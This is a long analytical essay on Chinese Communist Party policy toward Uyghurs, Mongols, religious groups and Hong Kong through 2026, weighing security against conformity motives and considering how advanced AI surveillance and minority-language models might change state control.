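Most of the system's rules caught people who were hard to track, whatever they believed, which fits the security motive better than the conformity motive. Some rules concerned religion, such as those on unauthorised preaching and donations to mosques. Human Rights Watch concludes that countering real terrorism was not a central goal of the system, since most of the behaviour it flagged has no clear link to terrorism. That may go too far, because police who feared bombings would also look into borrowed cars, vanished phones and unexplained power tools, even though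 nearly everyone they investigated would be innocent.

The home visits fit it less well. From December 2017 the authorities sent over a million officials to stay with mainly rural families, and in 2018 the stays lasted at least five days every two months. People who had hosted them told OHCHR that they could not pray or speak their own language during the visits. All this took an enormous amount of labour, and one official complained that colleagues' eyes were red from keeping up with the IJOP's demands. With much better AI, the need for labour would no longer limit this kind of surveillance.

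### The fall in births

Official statistics show that Xinjiang's birth rate fell by almost half, from 15.88 per thousand people in 2017 to 8.14 in 2019. The rate for China as a whole fell by about a sixth over the same period, to 10.48. Majority-Uyghur areas account for most of Xinjiang's decline. In Hotan, which is 96% Uyghur, the rate fell from 20.94 in 2016 to 8.58 in 2018. Doctors in Xinjiang performed 243 sterilisations per 100,000 people in 2018, compared with 32 nationally.

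Until 2017 minority couples could have one more child than Han couples. The regional government then raised the Han limit to match, so that all couples could have two children in towns and three in the countryside. It also tripled the fine for exceeding the limit and enforced the limit much more strictly. Some county rules prescribed internment for violations. Several women told OHCHR that officials had forced them to have abortions or be fitted with contraceptive devices.

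The government attributes the fall in the birth rate to urbanisation and to the waning of religious extremism, which it blames for early marriage and frequent births. It also points out that the Uyghur population grew from 10 million to 11.6 million between the 2010 and 2020 censuses. Those figures may well be right, but most of that decade came before the change in enforcement, and urbanisation is too slow to halve a birth rate in two years. Neither of the two motives explains this policy very well. Reducing births does not make anyone more loyal, and it would reduce the number of possible rebels only after 15 or 20 years.

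### The UN's finding and Beijing's reply

OHCHR concluded that the detention of Uyghurs and other Muslims "may constitute international crimes, in particular crimes against humanity". It did not use the word genocide, which the US government had used in January 2021. China opposed the assessment's release, and in October 2022 the UN Human Rights Council voted by 19 to 17 not to debate it.

Beijing says that the issue is terrorism and separatism, that the centres were "schools by nature", and that trainees could leave whenever they wished. Every former detainee OHCHR interviewed contradicted the last claim, which also conflicts with a 2019 government paper, according to which police or courts decided who went. The claim about terrorism deserves more weight. The government reports no terrorist attacks in Xinjiang since 2016, and many people there, including Uyghurs, must have been relieved.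 But there had been few attackers, and a much narrower campaign might also have stopped them. If the danger has passed, it is also harder to explain why the Party has kept tightening its policy towards minorities.

### Inner Mongolia and the 2026 law

Some of that tightening happened in Inner Mongolia, a northern region with several million ethnic Mongols, where pupils could once study much of the curriculum in Mongolian. In 2020 Chinese-language textbooks replaced Mongolian ones, WTOP reports, and huge protests followed. Parents kept children at home. The authorities cracked down and then, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China’s New Ethnic Unity Law* (2026), purged ethnic Mongolian officials who seemed half-hearted about the new policy.

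The Law on Promoting Ethnic Unity and Progress makes that approach national. The legislature passed it on 12 March 2026 by 2,756 votes to 3, with 3 abstentions, according to Reuters (2026), and it came into force on 1 July. It covers all 56 official ethnic groups, of which the Han make up over 91% of the population. Wei (2026), in *Law on Promoting Ethnic Unity and Progress*, sets the final text beside two earlier drafts. Its main requirements are these:

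- Schools must use Mandarin as their basic language of instruction, and the state is to see that children learn it before they start school.
- Where public bodies display Mandarin and a minority language together, Mandarin must be more prominent.
- Parents must teach their children to love the Communist Party, and may not teach them ideas that harm ethnic unity.
- Local governments must use housing, planning and employment policy to mix ethnic groups.
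- Internet companies must remove and report material that damages ethnic unity.

The first draft of the law, from September 2025, had no general rule on the language of instruction, but the second draft added one. The final law still commits the state to respecting and protecting the study and use of minority languages, and it does not ban parents from speaking Uyghur or Mongolian at home.

By contrast, a 1984 law on regional autonomy provided for teaching in minority languages and warned against Han chauvinism. The Party passed it partly to repair ethnic relations after the Cultural Revolution. The Council on Foreign Relations points out that the new law contains no such warning. The older law remains in force, and in China Daily's *Proposed law aims to enhance ethnic unity and safeguard rights in China* (2026), a spokesman for the legislature described the two as coordinated. But in OPB's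 *China is expected to push for an ethnic unity law* (2026), James Leibold, a specialist on China's ethnic policy, calls the new law "a death nail" in the promise of meaningful autonomy. That autonomy was always more limited than promised, because the Party secretary of an autonomous region, who is usually Han, outranks its minority chairman. Still, there were schools that taught in Mongolian, and people protested when they lost them.

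The government defends the policy mostly by pointing to development. Xinhua's *China adopts law to promote ethnic unity and development* (2026) reports that the economies of the five autonomous regions grew by 5.6% a year between 2020 and 2024, faster than the country as a whole, and that all 420 poor counties in autonomous areas have escaped absolute poverty. A child who speaks good Mandarin can study and work anywhere in China, and many minority parents want that for their children. Democracies can also require a single language of instruction. France's constitutional court, for example, ruled in 2021 against state schools that teach mainly in Breton or Basque.

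However, French parents who dislike the ruling can campaign against it, and no French law requires them to raise their children to love the governing party. Critics fear that Chinese officials will now treat requests for cultural autonomy as separatism (Dang 2026, in *China*). The European Parliament voted 439 to 52, with 71 abstentions, to urge China to repeal the law.

The law has been in force for only five months, and the first school year under it began in September. It probably changed little in classrooms in Xinjiang, Tibet and Inner Mongolia, where Mandarin was already the main teaching language. It matters more in places where some schools still taught in a minority language. Its effects on how well children speak those languages will take years to appear.

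### Models that read minority languages

Speakers of China's smaller languages have had a little more privacy online than other people in the country, because the models that censor the Chinese internet process those languages poorly. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), explains that companies have had little reason to fix this. China has about 12 million Uyghurs, 6 million Tibetans, 6 million Mongolians and 1.7 million Koreans, which is a small market for an expensive model, so the state has paid for the work itself.

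In 2023 the education ministry set up a national laboratory at Minzu University in Beijing that builds language models in Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean. One of its main research areas is using these models to analyse public opinion. It plans a "prevention and control platform" that would collect text, pictures, emoticons and video, judge the feelings they express, follow topics as they spread and give officials early warning. On its website, the laboratory justifies the platform by warning that people with "ulterior motives" could spread rumours and set off serious incidents. In June 2025 the city of Lhasa announced a project to develop Tibetan models, giving long-term stability as one reason.

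Ryan and colleagues drew on websites, procurement notices and official announcements, which are better evidence of what the state wants than of what it has working, though they report that some systems are already being tested. The list includes Korean, even though China's ethnic Koreans have no recent history of separatism. This may only mean that censors want to monitor Korean as thoroughly as they monitor Chinese. AI models are improving so quickly that their weakness in less widely spoken languages is unlikely to protect the speakers for long.

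### What each motive predicts

The security motive explains the timing and location of internment, which came within a few years of serious attacks, in the region most of the attackers came from. Fear can also explain some of the excess, because an official who let a bomber go would suffer far more than one who interned a hundred harmless farmers. The security motive explains less of what happened inside the centres and in people's homes. A government that wanted only quiet could have accepted outward obedience, but this one demanded self-criticism from detainees and sent officials to live with families who had done nothing.

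Inner Mongolia suggests that the Party is motivated more by a desire for conformity than by fear. The evidence is clearer there than in Xinjiang because Inner Mongolia had no terrorism, and its last large ethnic protests had been in 2011, after a coal truck killed a herder. The Party changed the textbooks anyway, which set off the region's biggest unrest in years, and then applied a similar rule to the whole country.

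There is also a long-term security argument for assimilation. In 2011 two scholars, Hu Angang and Hu Lianhe, called for a "second generation" of ethnic policies that would merge China's peoples into one nation. They pointed to the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia, which had given their nationalities separate republics and then broken up along those borders. An official who finds this convincing would see a Mongolian-language classroom as a small danger now and perhaps a large one in 2070. Other defenders of the new law appeal to national greatness. Wang Yiwei, a Chinese scholar of international relations, writes that China can achieve its "great rejuvenation" only if the Chinese nation first achieves "great unity".

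Both lines of thought support the same law today, but they would lead to different policies if AI made rebellion and secession impossible. If officials mainly fear a break-up, the Party could then safely reopen minority-language schools, release the people it imprisoned in 2017 and return confiscated passports. It might not do so, since cheap automated surveillance would give it little reason to stop watching. If officials want a single identity for its own sake, they would probably intern fewer people, because fewer would resist, but keep the rules on schools and families and enforce them better. An AI tutor could speak Mandarin to every three-year-old in Tibet, and phones could report what parents say about the Party.

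Machine translation may show whether the Party promotes Mandarin for economic development or for other reasons. The best practical argument for Mandarin is that people need it to get good jobs. That argument is much weaker once a phone can interpret perfectly between Tibetan and Mandarin and machines do most jobs. If the Party still insisted on Mandarin from pre-school, economic development could no longer be the reason.

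On present evidence, the conformity motive seems to explain the 2026 law better, though not the internment. By the government's own account, Xinjiang had gone more than nine years without an attack when the law passed, yet the Party tightened its policy across the country. The policy is a better guide to life inside China than elsewhere, because it aims to unite only the peoples the Party regards as Chinese. For those peoples, a softer Party might come too late. A later government could reopen Mongolian schools within a year, but it would struggle to find teachers if two generations had grown up unable to read the language.

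## Religion under Party direction

The Party is officially atheist, but it has not tried to abolish religion since the Cultural Revolution, when officials and Red Guards closed nearly every temple, church and mosque in China. A 1982 Party directive, Document 19, let believers reopen them. It predicted that religion would die out only after a very long time, and it warned that force would backfire. By the government's count, China had nearly 200 million believers, 380,000 clergy and 144,000 registered places of worship in 2018. But the Party insists on approving the leaders of religious organisations and on having those organisations teach loyalty to it.

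### Registration and "Sinicization"

The state recognises five religions: Buddhism, Taoism, Islam, Catholicism and Protestantism. Each has a state-sponsored national association, such as the Chinese Catholic Patriotic Association. Believers may legally worship together only at registered venues, and clergy must be certified by an association and listed in a state database. Party members may not belong to any religion. Since 2018 the associations have answered directly to the United Front Work Department, the Party body that manages relations with groups outside the Party.

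In 2015, Xi began calling for the "Sinicization" of religion, which means making religions conform to the Party's idea of Chinese identity and socialism. The policy applies even to religions that began in China, and the Taoist association has its own Sinicization plan. Rules that took effect in September 2023 require every religious venue to uphold the Party's leadership. Sermons must reflect the Party's twelve "core socialist values", and new buildings should look Chinese. International Campaign for Tibet's *New religious affairs order requires adherence to CCP* (2023) reproduces the rules in English. Seminaries teach Xi's ideas alongside scripture, and the official Protestant bodies' plan for 2018 to 2022 called for work on a newly annotated Bible.

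Officials justify these controls by citing foreign infiltration, extremism and social order, and they can point to some historical examples. In the nineteenth century, foreign powers forced China to admit missionaries, and a rebel who believed he was the younger brother of Jesus started a civil war that killed at least 20 million people. The Catholic Church later helped to end communist rule in Poland. More recent examples include the attacks by Uyghurs in 2013 and 2014. Also in 2014, members of a small apocalyptic group beat a woman to death in a McDonald's in Shandong after she refused to give them her phone number.

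Religious groups that accept the rules can do fairly well. According to the government, China had about 700,000 Protestants in 1949 and 38 million in 2018, though some survey estimates are lower. A Nanjing press run by a Chinese Christian charity and a foreign Bible society has printed more than 200 million Bibles. The state pays to restore famous monasteries and enrols many clergy in social insurance. An abbot who depends on officials for his certificate and the upkeep of his monastery is unlikely to oppose them.

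### Hui mosques

The Hui are about 11 million Muslims who mostly speak Chinese and live throughout China. They have no modern separatist movement, and for decades officials held them up as an example to the Uyghurs. The Party has restricted Islam among the Hui too, so it does not restrict the religion only where it fears rebellion.

Since about 2018, local authorities have removed domes, minarets and Arabic lettering from mosques across the north-west, and have closed or merged many mosques under a policy called "consolidation". In 2023 Human Rights Watch used satellite images and videos to study two villages in Ningxia, a region with a large Hui population. Officials had removed the domes and minarets from all seven of the villages' mosques and torn down the main buildings of three. Two academics, Hannah Theaker and David Stroup, estimated that about 1,300 mosques in Ningxia, a third of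 those registered, had closed since 2020.

Some Hui resisted. In 2018 a large crowd occupied the Grand Mosque at Weizhou to stop its demolition. Officials backed down but later replaced its domes with Chinese-style roofs. In May 2023 residents of Nagu, a town in the south-western province of Yunnan, fought riot police over their mosque's dome, which workers removed within about a year. The nearby mosque at Shadian, one of the last big Arab-style mosques, lost its domes in early 2024. The ethnic unity law that took effect in July 2026 makes officials unlikely to reverse this policy soon.

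The conformity motive explains the removal of mosque domes better than security does. Removing a dome doesn't make it harder for people to organise, as closing a mosque does, and at Nagu it turned peaceful citizens against the police. The officials' security argument, that domes are a sign of "Arabization", which they see as an early step towards extremism, is weak. Most Hui can still pray, but they have fewer mosques to pray in, and those mosques look more like the Party's idea of China.

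### Zion Church and other unregistered Protestants

Many Protestants worship in unregistered "house churches", often because they don't accept that an atheist party should supervise a church. Local officials used to ignore many of these congregations as long as they stayed small.

Pastor Ezra Jin Mingri founded Beijing's Zion Church in 2007, and it became one of the largest unregistered churches. The authorities shut its main congregation in 2018 after it refused to install surveillance cameras, according to *China lifts bail restrictions on 4 Zion Church members; 8 remain detained* (2026), an article by ChinaAid, a Christian advocacy group in Texas. Zion continued with small gatherings and online services. In October 2025, police in several cities detained nearly 30 of its pastors and staff. The Associated Press's *Pastor freed from prison in China weeks after Trump requested his release*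 (2026) lists 18 detained leaders, including Jin, and describes the operation as one of China's largest against a single church in decades.

Police first accused the 18 of illegally using information networks, according to *A year after the Zion 8 were formally arrested*, a post by the British religious-freedom group CSW. Eight of them now face charges of fraud or illegal business operations. Their supporters say these charges treat voluntary offerings as fraud and religious training as an unlicensed business. ChinaAid reports that prosecutors took the case to court in July 2026 but asked in October for more investigation, citing insufficient evidence. On 10 November the authorities lifted bail restrictions on four other members, but the eight were still in detention.

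Jin himself was freed after Donald Trump raised the case with Xi in Beijing in May 2026, and he landed in Los Angeles on 4 July. Xi gave up little, since Jin can't easily run a church in Beijing from California, but the release shows that foreign pressure still has some effect. If the Party controlled the world, there would be no foreign governments to apply that pressure.

Christians outside Zion have been prosecuted too. In Xi'an, two leaders of the Light of Zion Church went on trial for fraud in November 2026, also over offerings, and a third was due in court on 30 November. In a letter cited by the advocacy network Chinese Human Rights Defenders, one pastor's family alleges that officials pressed churchgoers to call their gifts fraudulent. The family also says that prosecutors never questioned the 235 people they listed as victims. ChinaAid's *Four Guizhou Christians face trial in case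 linked to Sunday school* (2026) describes a prosecution in the south-west that supporters say criminalises children's classes. In the north-east, a pastor and three members of a fellowship in Shenyang were due to stand trial on "cult" charges in late November, more than 16 months after the first arrests, according to ChinaAid's *Chinese pastor, 3 church members face trial after lengthy detentions* (2026).

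These accounts come almost entirely from the defendants' side, and some pastors do misuse donations. But if officials in Xi'an pressured the supposed victims, as the family alleges, those people's statements are poor evidence of fraud.

Security concerns would explain why officials disliked Zion, which had members in many cities, its own money and friends abroad. Its leaders had also rejected the cameras that might have reassured the police. A village Sunday school is much less dangerous. Officials may object to it because children who learn about God at seven are harder to win over to the Party's view later, a concern more about belief than public order.

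### Bishops and the Vatican

For Catholics, the rival authority is the pope. Canon law gives him the final decision on who becomes a bishop, but for decades the Patriotic Association installed bishops without his consent, while an underground church stayed loyal to him. In September 2018 the Vatican and Beijing signed a provisional agreement on appointing bishops, which they most recently renewed in 2024 for four years. They have never published the text. In practice, Chinese bodies put forward a candidate and the pope approves him.

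The agreement still operated in 2026. Shi (2026), in *Vatican, Beijing agree on new China bishop as ordination fills 20-year vacancy*, reports that Pope Leo XIV approved a bishop for Chifeng, in Inner Mongolia, on 15 June. The last bishop there, who died in 2006, had taken office without the pope's mandate, so Rome gained a bishop it had approved. But a deputy chairman of the Patriotic Association presided at the ordination. The Catholic Herald, in *China deal under scrutiny as Leo approves bishop for vacant diocese*, reports that Leo then approved another candidate whom the state church had selected, although critics asked whether the candidate had helped to persecute Catholics.

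Beijing has not always waited for the pope's approval before assigning bishops. In April 2023 it moved a bishop to Shanghai on its own authority, and Pope Francis accepted the move three months later. China's 2021 rules on clergy don't mention the pope when describing how a Catholic bishop takes office.

In October 2026, Archbishop Paul Gallagher, in effect the Vatican's foreign minister, acknowledged the deal's flaws but called it better than nothing, The Catholic Herald reports in *Vatican foreign minister* (2026). A week later, Cardinal Pietro Parolin, the secretary of state, confirmed that the Pope had assented to the appointments and said there had been no change in policy, according to Limbu (2026), in *Cardinal Parolin confirms Pope Leo’s approval of China bishop appointments*.

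Chinese Catholics are allowed to revere the pope and pray for him at Mass. Since its 2018 agreement with the Vatican on appointing bishops, the Party has also accepted that his approval carries some weight, though it still controls which candidates are submitted to him. A party trying to eliminate Catholic belief would have no use for such an agreement.

### The next Dalai Lama

Tibetan Buddhists believe that certain teachers, called lamas, are reborn, and that a search can identify the child each has returned as. The most revered is the Dalai Lama, who fled to India in 1959 and is now 91. The Party regards him as a separatist, although since the 1980s he has asked for autonomy within China rather than independence.

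The State Administration for Religious Affairs' *Management Measures for the Reincarnation of Living Buddhas in Tibetan Buddhism* (2007) require state approval for reincarnations. A monastery or local Buddhist association applies to the local government, which passes the application up to the province. The more important the lama, the higher the office that decides, up to the State Council. The measures also forbid foreign organisations and individuals to interfere, which excludes the Dalai Lama. In *New Legal Measures Assert Unprecedented Control Over Tibetan Buddhist Reincarnation* (2008), the US Congressional-Executive Commission on China warned that the measures could make Tibetan Buddhism a less substantial religion, managed much more fully by the state.

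The case of the Panchen Lama, the second most prominent figure in the largest school of Tibetan Buddhism, shows how a disputed succession can end. In May 1995 the Dalai Lama recognised a six-year-old boy, Gedhun Choekyi Nyima, as the Panchen Lama. Chinese authorities took the boy away within days, and the public has not seen him since. Beijing says he is an adult with a job who wants privacy. That November it installed another boy, whom officials had chosen by drawing lots from a golden urn. Beijing has a precedent for this ritual, which a Qing emperor introduced in the 1790s, but the urn was not always used. Several Dalai Lamas, including the present one, took office without it.

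The Dalai Lama declared in *Statement Affirming the Continuation of the Institution of Dalai Lama* (2025) that he would have a successor and that only his own trust could recognise that successor. Beijing maintains that it will approve the successor through an old ritual, according to The Week's *Dalai Lama says his institution will continue* (2025). Neither side had changed its position by late 2026, so there will probably be two rival Dalai Lamas one day.

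International Campaign for Tibet's *From Spiritual Lineage to Party Guidelines* (2026) argues that Beijing is giving the Party a role in every part of Buddhist practice to weaken the bond between teacher and disciple before the Dalai Lama dies. Penpa Tsering, who leads the Tibetan government in exile, says in IANS's *China wants to control next Dalai Lama* (2026) that monks have to study Xi's ideas at the expense of religious scholarship. Both oppose Beijing, but the published rules on religious venues are consistent with their claims.

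The Party wants a Dalai Lama who will obey it and whom Tibetans will obey. When the current Dalai Lama suggested about a decade ago that he might be the last, a senior Tibetan official of the Chinese state accused him of profaning the religion. If the Party wanted to end Tibetan Buddhism, it would have welcomed the idea.

### Falun Gong

The Party has not allowed Falun Gong such a bargain. Li Hongzhi founded the movement in 1992, combining slow breathing exercises with moral and spiritual teachings. It spread quickly, including among Party members and officers, and early government estimates put its following in the tens of millions. On 25 April 1999, about 10,000 practitioners stood quietly around the leadership compound in Beijing to protest against arrests and hostile press coverage. The security services had not expected the protest. In June, Jiang Zemin, then the Party's leader, set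 up a special office to deal with the movement, and the government banned Falun Gong in July.

Beijing calls Falun Gong a cult and says that more than 1,000 followers died, many because they refused medical treatment. The writings of its founder, Li Hongzhi, discourage reliance on medicine, so some of the reported deaths may be real. But the state's response went far beyond public health. Police sent large numbers of practitioners to labour camps, often without trial, and many died in custody. In 2019 an unofficial tribunal in London, chaired by the British barrister Geoffrey Nice, concluded that China had killed prisoners for their organs on a significant scale and that Falun Gong members were probably the main source. Beijing denies this, and the evidence is largely circumstantial.

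The Party's fear of the movement explains the ban well, since few organisations in China apart from the Party could have brought 10,000 people to that spot unannounced. Fear does less to explain "transformation", the programme in which officials pressed detainees, including people who had only practised at home, to renounce their beliefs in writing. The ban remains in place after 27 years, long after the movement lost any capacity for mass protest inside China. However, the movement's media businesses abroad now campaign against the Party, which gives officials a new reason to keep the ban.

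### Authorities above the Party

Jin's daughter told a US congressional committee that her father wanted a church with "God as the sole head". Most Christians would find that ordinary, but under the Party's rules it is close to refusing to register. Anyone who believes that some authority outranks the Party faces the same difficulty. Muslims and Buddhists are allowed to believe this privately, and many do, but they get into trouble when they choose their own leaders, teach children or say in public that the Party is wrong by a standard it did not set.

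Secular worldviews can make the same claim. Someone who thinks that human rights bind every government, or that open argument might show the Party's values to be mistaken, also appeals to something above it. In one respect that person is worse off than a Catholic, because there is no patriotic association for moral philosophers and no agreement under which they may keep a reduced version of their independence. (Universities give them some room, under Party committees.)

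Advanced AI could make the Party more relaxed about religious organisations. Zion Church in Beijing lost its building because it refused to install surveillance cameras. If officials could use software to monitor every sermon in the country, and no congregation could threaten the state, they might let many more churches open. Some congregations would welcome this, even with the monitoring. People who mainly want to worship would be freer than they are today.

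Control over leaders and teaching would probably last longer, because it takes little effort and its effects build up. State-selected bishops ordain the next priests, and a boy raised by state tutors as the Dalai Lama would one day help to recognise other lamas. A government that had locked in its power could continue this for two or three generations, by which time a religion could still have its buildings, festivals and most of its members but have lost the ability to criticise the Party.

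It is less clear how far the Party would want to extend this control beyond China. It has shown no interest in choosing Catholic bishops in Brazil, for example. But after Mongolia, an independent and largely Buddhist country, hosted the Dalai Lama in November 2016, Beijing postponed loan talks and charged new fees on Mongolian goods crossing the border. Within about a month, Mongolia's foreign minister said the government would not let the Dalai Lama visit again.

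## Hong Kong after 2019

When Britain handed back Hong Kong in 1997, the Party took over a population that was both rich and used to political freedom. It has never governed such a population on the mainland. Hong Kong's output per head in 2019 was about US$48,000, higher than Britain's and nearly five times the mainland's. The city had independent courts, very few murders, and newspapers that attacked the Party's leaders every day. It also had some of the world's least affordable flats, which Chinese state media later blamed for the unrest.

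### The promises

Britain and China signed the Joint Declaration on Hong Kong's future in December 1984. Both governments registered it with the United Nations, and the Hong Kong Year Books' *Implementation of the Sino-British Joint Declaration* (1995), written under British rule, describes it as legally binding. In the text, which the Hong Kong government still publishes, Beijing promised the city a high degree of autonomy in everything except foreign affairs and defence. Local courts would make final rulings, and the city's own government would keep public order. The law would protect private property and the freedoms of speech, the press, assembly and religion. Beijing promised to keep these arrangements unchanged for 50 years.

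China's legislature wrote these policies into the Basic Law, Hong Kong's constitution, in 1990. Article 5, in WIPO's *The Basic Law of the Hong Kong Special Administrative Region*, preserves the capitalist system and way of life for the same 50 years. The Basic Law went further than the treaty on elections. The Declaration had said only that Beijing would appoint the chief executive, who heads the city's government, after local "elections or consultations". Article 45, in China Daily's *Basic Law of the Hong Kong Special Administrative Region* (2016), calls universal suffrage the "ultimate aim". The treaty plainly promised a free press, but critics overstate their case when they say it also promised full democracy.

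The Basic Law also gave the Standing Committee of China's legislature the power to interpret it and to apply some national laws directly to Hong Kong. So the Party, which controls that committee, could decide what its own promise meant. Article 23 required Hong Kong to pass its own laws against offences such as subversion. The city's government introduced a bill to do this in 2003 but dropped it after about half a million people marched in protest.

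### From protest to the security law

In August 2014 Beijing offered universal suffrage on the condition that a committee of 1,200 people, most of them loyal to it, would choose the two or three candidates. Protesters occupied major roads for 79 days. Beijing conceded nothing, the police cleared the last camps in December, and opposition legislators voted the offer down the next year.

The 2019 protests began over a bill to allow extradition to the mainland. Organisers claimed that a million people marched on 9 June and nearly two million a week later, while the police put the peaks at 240,000 and 338,000. The government suspended the bill between the two marches and promised in September to withdraw it, but by then protesters also wanted free elections and an inquiry into the police. Some protesters stormed the legislature, threw petrol bombs and wrecked metro stations. One attacker set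 fire to a man who was arguing with protesters, and a 70-year-old cleaner died after a brick hit him during a street clash. Government supporters were violent too, most notoriously when men in white shirts beat passengers at Yuen Long station. The police fired about 16,000 rounds of tear gas and arrested more than 10,000 people.

In November 2019, at the height of the violence, 71% of voters turned out for district council elections, and pro-democracy candidates won control of 17 of the 18 councils. That made it hard for Beijing to believe that a silent majority was on its side.

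The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress passed the National Security Law on 30 June 2020 without a vote in Hong Kong's legislature. Residents first saw the text when it took effect at 11 p.m. that day.

### How the controls work

The law created four groups of offences: secession, subversion, terrorist activities and collusion with foreign forces. *The Law of the People’s Republic of China on Safeguarding National Security* (2020), in the Hong Kong government's translation, criminalises secession "whether or not by force" and subversion by force or "other unlawful means". Collusion includes asking a foreign country to impose sanctions. The maximum penalty is life imprisonment, and ringleaders in secession or subversion face at least ten years in prison.

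The law also changed how trials work:

- A judge may grant bail only with sufficient grounds to believe that the defendant will not go on endangering national security. The UK government's *Country policy and information note* (2025) reports that most people charged with security offences stay in custody.
- The chief executive designates the judges for these cases, for a year at a time. Judges lose the designation if they say anything that endangers national security.
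- The secretary for justice can replace the jury with three of these judges.
- If a court has to decide whether an act involves national security, it must ask the chief executive, whose answer binds it.

The law applies to anyone, anywhere, so a Canadian who campaigns in Toronto for sanctions against Hong Kong could be breaking it. Mainland security officers have an office in the city that its courts have no jurisdiction over, and in some circumstances Beijing can move a case to a mainland court. The law overrides local legislation, and the Standing Committee can interpret it. The committee first did so in December 2022, after Hong Kong's top court let the newspaper owner Jimmy Lai hire a British barrister. It ruled that such decisions needed the chief executive's approval, and the barrister never appeared at the trial.

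In March 2021 China's national legislature ordered that only "patriots" should govern Hong Kong. A government committee now vets every candidate, and nobody can challenge its decisions in court. Beijing also enlarged the city's legislature while cutting the number of members directly elected by the public. Two years later, the Hong Kong government also cut the number of directly elected seats on district councils.

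| Election | Seats chosen by district voters | Turnout |
|---|---|---|
| Legislature, 2016 | 35 of 70 | 58% |
| District councils, 2019 | 452 of 479 | 71% |
| Legislature, 2021 | 20 of 90 | 30% |
| District councils, 2023 | 88 of 470 | 28% |
| Legislature, 2025 | 20 of 90 | 32% |

Hong Kong residents may choose not to vote, but urging others not to vote is a crime. Brian Wong (2026) reports in *Hong Kong's top court rejects challenge to law* that the judges upheld the ban in June as a proportionate response to organised boycotts.

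In March 2024, the new legislature passed the security laws that the 2003 marchers had stopped. It took 11 days, and the vote was 89 to 0. The ordinance covers treason, sabotage, espionage and "external interference", and raises the maximum sentence for sedition from two years to seven, or ten if a foreign force is involved. The police can hold a suspect for up to 16 days without charge. The first person convicted of sedition under it got 14 months in prison for wearing a T-shirt with a 2019 protest slogan.

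### The prosecutions

By early April 2026 the Hong Kong authorities had arrested 394 people on suspicion of endangering national security, charged 208 and convicted 180. The figures come from an article by China's Ministry of State Security, which the Chinese-language site Huaqiao reprinted in *394 People Arrested on Suspicion of Endangering National Security* (2026). The arrests amount to one for every 19,000 residents, a far lower rate than Xinjiang's. But the authorities chose their targets carefully, and the 394 include most of the opposition's former leaders.

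The largest case concerned an unofficial primary in July 2020, in which about 610,000 people voted to choose opposition candidates for the legislature. The plan was to win a majority and then veto the budget until the chief executive had to resign, which the Basic Law allows for. The government postponed the legislative election, citing Covid, and later charged 47 of the organisers and candidates with conspiracy to commit subversion. The judges held that using the veto in this way would be "unlawful means", although it involved no violence. They acquitted two defendants, and the other 45 pleaded guilty or were convicted and received sentences ranging from four years and two months to ten years, according to Hong Kong China News Agency's *11 People in the "35+ Subversion Case" Seek Final Appeal* (2026).

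The Court of Appeal rejected all the appeals in February 2026. The blogger biglychee (2026) notes in *In the courts* that the court allowed 11 of the 45 to apply to the top court in August, and adds that Beijing could override a ruling it disliked. The top court will consider whether to hear them on 10 December, according to The Witness' *11 Defendants in the 47 Case Apply for Final Appeal* (2026).

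Jimmy Lai founded *Apple Daily*, the city's main pro-democracy newspaper, and has been in custody since December 2020. In December 2025 three judges convicted him of two conspiracies to collude with foreign forces and one to publish seditious articles. In February 2026 they sentenced him to 20 years. He is in his late seventies and is unlikely to outlive the sentence. The Committee to Protect Journalists' *Jimmy Lai sentenced to 20 years in prison* (2026) reports that his former colleagues received six to ten years. Lai will not appeal, although he got an earlier fraud conviction overturned.

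The Straits Times' *Hong Kong court hears government’s bid to seize millions in assets* (2026) reports that the government is also seeking more than HK$120 million (about US$15.7 million) of Lai's assets, including company shares and a bail deposit from the fraud case. A government lawyer argued that this would cut off a source of funding for crime. Lai's lawyer answered that it would simply punish him again. On 1 December the judges put off their ruling for up to six months, according to The News International's *Jimmy Lai asset seizure gets postponed* (2026). Foreign pressure helped to free Pastor Jin but has not freed Lai. Trump acknowledged in November that Xi had not agreed to release Lai, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump casts doubt on Jimmy Lai’s release ahead of Xi meeting* (2026).

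Joshua Wong, who became famous as a teenage protest leader, was due to leave prison in January 2027 after serving his sentence in the case of the 47. In November 2026, after he pleaded guilty to collusion, a court sentenced him to ten years. ABC News' *Joshua Wong appeals his 10-year prison term* (2026) describes a statement in which he mentions reposting other people's social media posts and urging foreign companies to consider ending business with the Hong Kong police. He appealed on 3 December.

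Many organisations closed before a court had convicted them of anything. In June 2021 hundreds of police officers raided *Apple Daily* and the government froze its accounts. Unable to pay its staff, the paper printed its last edition a week later. The news sites Stand News and Citizen News shut within the next seven months. The teachers' union, with 95,000 members, disbanded in 2021, and the Democratic Party, once the largest opposition party, voted to dissolve itself in December 2025. By then more than 160,000 people, about 2% of Hong Kong's population, had moved to Britain on a visa it created for Hongkongers, though arrivals from the mainland have largely replaced them.

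### Beijing's account and what it left alone

The Hong Kong Department of Justice blames a lack of security laws for the unrest of 2019, which it calls a "colour revolution". Beijing uses that term for popular uprisings it believes the West stirs up. China's Ministry of State Security says that outside forces manipulated the unrest, and that the city has prospered since the security law restored order.

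Parts of the ministry's account are true. The violence was serious, and any government would have prosecuted people for it. Some activists did seek foreign help. Lai met the American vice-president in July 2019, and others lobbied Congress for sanctions. But foreign lobbying can't explain why hundreds of thousands of people marched, or how they voted that November. The ministry also gives the security law too much credit for the calm, since Covid had mostly emptied the streets months before the law passed. Elsewhere, the ministry wrote that Lai had admitted his guilt, when he had pleaded not guilty.

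The ministry's claim about prosperity is better founded. It cites rankings that put Hong Kong first for economic freedom and third among financial centres, and in 2025 companies raised more money from new share listings there than anywhere else. The currency is still freely convertible. In The Standard's *RTHK NSL Chronicles II*, the legal scholar Albert Chen says that the original common-law system has survived. Jonathan Sumption, a British judge who resigned from the top court in 2024, wrote that the rule of law was "profoundly compromised" wherever the government felt strongly. The two views are compatible if Chen is thinking of commercial disputes and Sumption of political cases.

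Most of private life also carried on as before, and for someone with no interest in politics, Hong Kong is still much freer than Shanghai. Residents can use Google and WhatsApp, travel, worship, trade and teach their children in Cantonese. Even the "patriots" in the legislature can disagree with the government on some matters. In September 2025 they rejected its bill to give same-sex couples limited rights, by 71 votes to 14.

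### Did wealth or the promise restrain the Party?

Hong Kong's wealth did not lead the Party to tolerate organised opposition. It may have delayed suppression, because the Party long had good reason not to frighten investors. Hong Kong's economy was about 18% the size of the mainland's in 1997 but less than 3% by 2019, so a loss of confidence there would have done the Party relatively little harm.

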